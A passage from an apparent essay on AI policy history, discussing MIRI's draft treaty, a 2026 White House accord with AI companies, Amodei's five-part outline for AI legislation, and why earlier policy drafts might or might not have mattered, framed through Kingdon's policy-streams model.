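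Research is the draft's weak point because engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, which gradually makes a fixed limit on computation ineffective. The draft therefore also bans some research, but that ban is hard to verify because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count physical objects.

MIRI did not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and so far it binds no one. MIRI wrote the draft for a time when world leaders had become aware of the danger, and called it "a starting point, not an ending point". This is what Kingdon called softening up, which MIRI had once argued against. The draft also cites precedents from earlier treaties beside its clauses, which should make it look less strange to diplomats.

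### The accord and Amodei's outline

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord contains no penalty, though it allows that the steps might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump also said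 he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

Auditors and board committees come from corporate finance, so executives and officials already understood them. This fits Kingdon's view that most new policy recombines familiar elements. It also suggests that officials in a hurry will choose familiar elements over ones AI specialists have prepared.

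Amodei published a much more demanding outline two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted Congress to slow it down. His law would have five parts, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training an advanced model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
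- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the model, and the government can block its release or even its training.
- Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to build the next one.
- The law controls how fast AI advances across the industry.

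The last part of Amodei's proposal would have an agency block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), investor Michael Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". This power is stronger than any in SB 1047, whose penalties Anthropic had thought premature two years earlier.

The outline does not bind any other company, and Anthropic's own steps are smaller than the ones it proposes. Parekh points out that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, whereas the proposed law would require 60 to 90. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said he wants a law because one company that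 defects is enough to put the public at risk.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised a comprehensive AI bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto such a bill. If so, Kingdon's problem and policy streams are ready, but the politics stream is not.

### Before anyone was paying attention

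In all these cases, hundreds of millions of people were using AI and politicians felt pressure to respond, yet Congress ignored a complete bill and California needed two attempts to pass a modest law. A similar proposal in 2005 would have had much worse chances and little existing practice to build on. SB 53 works largely because leading companies had been publishing safety plans since 2023, so the state could require what they were already doing voluntarily. In 2005 no company had such a plan or any reason to write one.

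More publicity might not have changed this. Signé cites a finding by the political scientist Daniel Schiff that public attention to AI on social media influences members of Congress when it is about the economy, but not when it is about ethics. Before 2013, AI risk received little public attention, and the people warning about it were not talking about jobs.

The recent cases are better evidence of whether old drafts would have helped in 2023. The drafts probably would not have supplied a missing idea, since licensing and compute thresholds were available in time. Most of their details would also have needed rewriting, as Hibbard's threshold shows. The advocates of 2023 lacked agreement among specialists, as had Clinton's health reform. Well-known AI researchers took opposing sides on SB 1047 partly because they had never before had to argue about a specific law. Ten years of drafts might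 have settled some of those arguments, but only if researchers had taken part, and in 2009 the AAAI panel thought the danger was too remote to need much discussion.

Early drafting could also have given advocates practice, which they could have got without help from the AI profession. Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters and other sudden events do not automatically open a policy window. Whether one opens depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to act. Twenty-five years after the Singularity Institute opened, members of Congress were asking it for legislation, and it prefaced its answer with "We are not policy experts".
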